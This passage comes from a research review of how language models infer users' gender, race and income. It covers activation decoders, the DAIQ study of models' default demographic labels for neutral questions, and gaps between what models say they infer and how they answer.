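Such an invention could come from what the decoder learned in training. It might recover the topic from the activations and then predict what sort of person asks about it. Giving an ordinary copy of the model only the text of the question would provide a baseline much like the wording floor for probes.

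One experiment suggests that the decoder does more than this. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons that influenced whether Llama-3.1-8B represented the user as French. Strengthening them made the model's output more French, and the decoder's answers changed with it, even though the user's message stayed the same and the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

A decoder's accuracy did not always predict how well it could be used to steer the model. A decoder that read only one middle layer was about as accurate as one that read every layer. But when Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations until each decoder's output changed to a different group, only the adjustments made with the all-layer decoder reliably changed the model's behaviour. TalkTuner's probes showed a similar mismatch between reading accuracy and steering.

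### More general decoders

Later decoders cover much more than users. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models as general-purpose explainers of activations.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared an activation oracle with two other methods on models that had internalised a particular gender for their user. The other methods were retrieval, which finds stored activations similar to the new one and needs no training for the task, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into separate features. The oracle did best when the prompt asked about the user directly, and retrieval did best on general questions whose answers depended on gender. The sparse autoencoder method was right only 58% of the time overall.

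The best method therefore depended on the kind of prompt, even when there was a definite gender to find. A harder test of whether methods name a gender by default would include models that had not internalised a gender and count how often each method named one anyway.

### Labels for neutral questions

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used only models' answers to measure their default guesses about an author. The study collected 212 questions with no explicit sign of who was asking, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" It asked models to look for clues about the author and then choose a gender and a race. The first version covered 19 models. A later version covered 18 and added income, location and education.

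Most models that chose a gender usually chose "male", and nearly all the racial labels were "White". In the first version, GPT-4.1 labelled 92% of the authors male, often while acknowledging that the question contained no clue. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave a gender for only 3% of the questions. In the later version, GPT-5 also rarely gave a gender.

The later version gives counts for three models, as part of a comparison of their replies:

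| Model | "Male" | "Female" | Share of these labels that were "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 105 | 64 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 41% |

Gemini's labels leaned female, so a male default is common but not universal. The models often gave no reason for "male" or called it statistically likely, but tended to support "female" with an association such as nursing, caregiving or an empathetic tone. This resembles the explanation suggested for the male reading in *What gives you away*, that women are recognised by cues and everyone else counts as a man.

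The order of the options might explain some of the defaults, because "male", "White" and "urban" came first in their lists. It can't explain all of them, because the models also favoured high income and high education, which came second.

Panda and colleagues treat any label as a mistake, because the questions don't identify their author. But a question's topic can still be evidence about who wrote it, and the labels don't show how much probability the model gave each one.

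They repeated the test with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and the share of each label barely changed. A model that gave "male" a 55% probability on every question would answer "male" every time at temperature 0 but about 55% of the time at temperature 1. The stable shares therefore suggest that the models tested this way leaned strongly towards one answer on most questions, at least by the time they had written out their reasoning.

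The instructions affected the labels more than the temperature did. When Panda and colleagues added an "Unknown" option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, nearly all the gender and race labels disappeared, though some models still labelled authors as highly educated. Because the new prompt made both changes at once, it isn't clear whether the added option or the instruction about stereotypes was responsible.

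### From labels to ordinary replies

The label a model gives when asked about a user may be unrelated to how it answers that user's question. To test this, Panda and colleagues compared a model's reply to a question without a stated gender with its replies when the user was said to be a man or a woman. This test resembles the one proposed for TalkTuner, but uses a stated gender instead of steering.

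They report that the plain reply was closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini labelled "male", the plain reply's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one. For questions labelled "female", it was closer to the female version. Gemini and Llama showed the same pattern, which suggests that the models assume a gender based on the topic more than they default to male.

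The paper's table labels these figures as distances, but its text describes a measure of similarity. Replies to the same question should be very similar, so values around 0.9 would be normal for a similarity score. If the figures are similarities, the result is reversed, and the plain replies were closer to the version for the other gender. Either way, the gaps are small, at 0.01 to 0.03.

### One model, several defaults

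Llama-3.1-8B's default guess about a user's gender depends on how researchers ask. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that after neutral conversations, "female" was always the least surprising description of the user to the model, while their probe's output was "no information". In the first version of the study by Panda and colleagues, the model's gender labels for neutral questions were fairly balanced.

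Choi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real PRISM conversations. When they asked Llama-3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Llama-3.1-8B gave more balanced results when asked for an obituary or the fact box of a Wikipedia biography, and they kept only the conversations where those two agreed. They found no suitable request for the 70B model. The kind of text requested may itself bias the answer, since most Wikipedia biographies are about men. Probing and asking did agree for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, as its probe leaned male and the model usually answered "male" when asked.

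Asking a model what it infers about a user may reveal little about the advice it gives that user, even when the answer is clear. In a 2026 experiment, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same question about salary. It suggested about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards what they earned, it estimated at least $800,000 for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Gemini may have inferred those incomes only when asked, or it may have inferred them earlier but not used them in its advice.

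Images can produce a similar gap between a model's answers and its activations. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of faceless workers. Most of the models used neutral descriptions until they had to choose a gender. They then called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the pictures. For some jobs, such as babysitting, they answered "male" even though their activations leaned towards words associated with women. That lean may reflect the job or the setting more than an estimate of the person's gender.
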